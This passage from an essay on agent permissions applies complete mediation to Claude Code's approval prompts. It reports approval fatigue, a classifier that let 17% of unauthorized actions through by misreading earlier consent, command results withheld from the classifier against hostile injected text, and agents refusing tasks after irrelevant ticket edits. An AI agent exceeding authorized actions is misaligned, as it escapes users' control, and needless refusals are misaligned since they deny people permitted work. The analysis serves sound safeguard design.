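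### Checking again without asking again

One objection to all this checking is that people already click through more permission prompts than they can read, and that repeatedly asking them to confirm their approvals will make them more careless. Saltzer and Schroeder recognized a related concern. One of their eight principles, psychological acceptability, requires protection to be easy enough that people routinely use it correctly.

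Figures from Anthropic show that permission prompts for agents often fail this test. An early account of auto mode reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of them, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97%. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so a high acceptance rate does not by itself prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

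If users approve 97% of safe commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones, an approval multiplies the odds that a command is safe by 0.97/0.864, or about 1.12. After 50 prompts, the factor is about 1.02, so an observer learns almost nothing from an approval. The estimate is rough because it combines data from ordinary users with data from paid testers, who were not working on their own projects and had less to lose. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published the results to support a change in the product. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

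Frequent prompts also push people toward permissions that don't expire. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the prompts altogether. A user who does either because they are tired of approving each action replaces many short-lived approvals with a single lasting one, which is more likely to go stale.

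Complete mediation requires the system to check whether a person's earlier decision still stands, and a program can do this by reading a register. The objection is a good one against asking people again, but complete mediation doesn't require that. In the earlier illustration, 2% of approvals lapse each week. If a company makes 1,000 payments, each a week after its approval, the program checks the register 1,000 times and finds that about 20 approvals have ended. Nobody sees a prompt for the other 980. Asking the managers again would produce 1,000 prompts, and by the fiftieth they would probably be approving them without reading them.

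Checking again leads to new questions when it finds a change, so a company has to be careful about which changes count. In one of Santos-Grueiro's LangChain tests, each approval depended on the entire ticket remaining the same. Changing a field that the agent had never read caused four refusals for Qwen and three for each of the other models. Each such refusal sends someone a new approval request even though nothing relevant has changed. Tying each approval only to the facts it was based on would prevent these requests. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid checking in more often than a simple task needs.

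Replacing the person with a classifier reduces the number of prompts but does not establish whether an old approval still holds. When Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorized, the classifier let 17% through. In most of the misses its engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something earlier in the session as consent, such as the approval of a similar action. As first described, the classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the results of those commands so that hostile text in them cannot affect the classifier's decisions. A withdrawal notice that arrived in a command's result, as the notices in the service study did, would therefore reach the agent but not the classifier.

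People still have to make the original decision, and they seem to judge some requests much more carefully than others. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to run a single action but 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval. A plan gives users something to disagree with, and they review it once instead of at every step. A company could ask its managers to approve a plan that names the suppliers, accounts and amounts, and have the payment service check before each payment that the approval is still valid.
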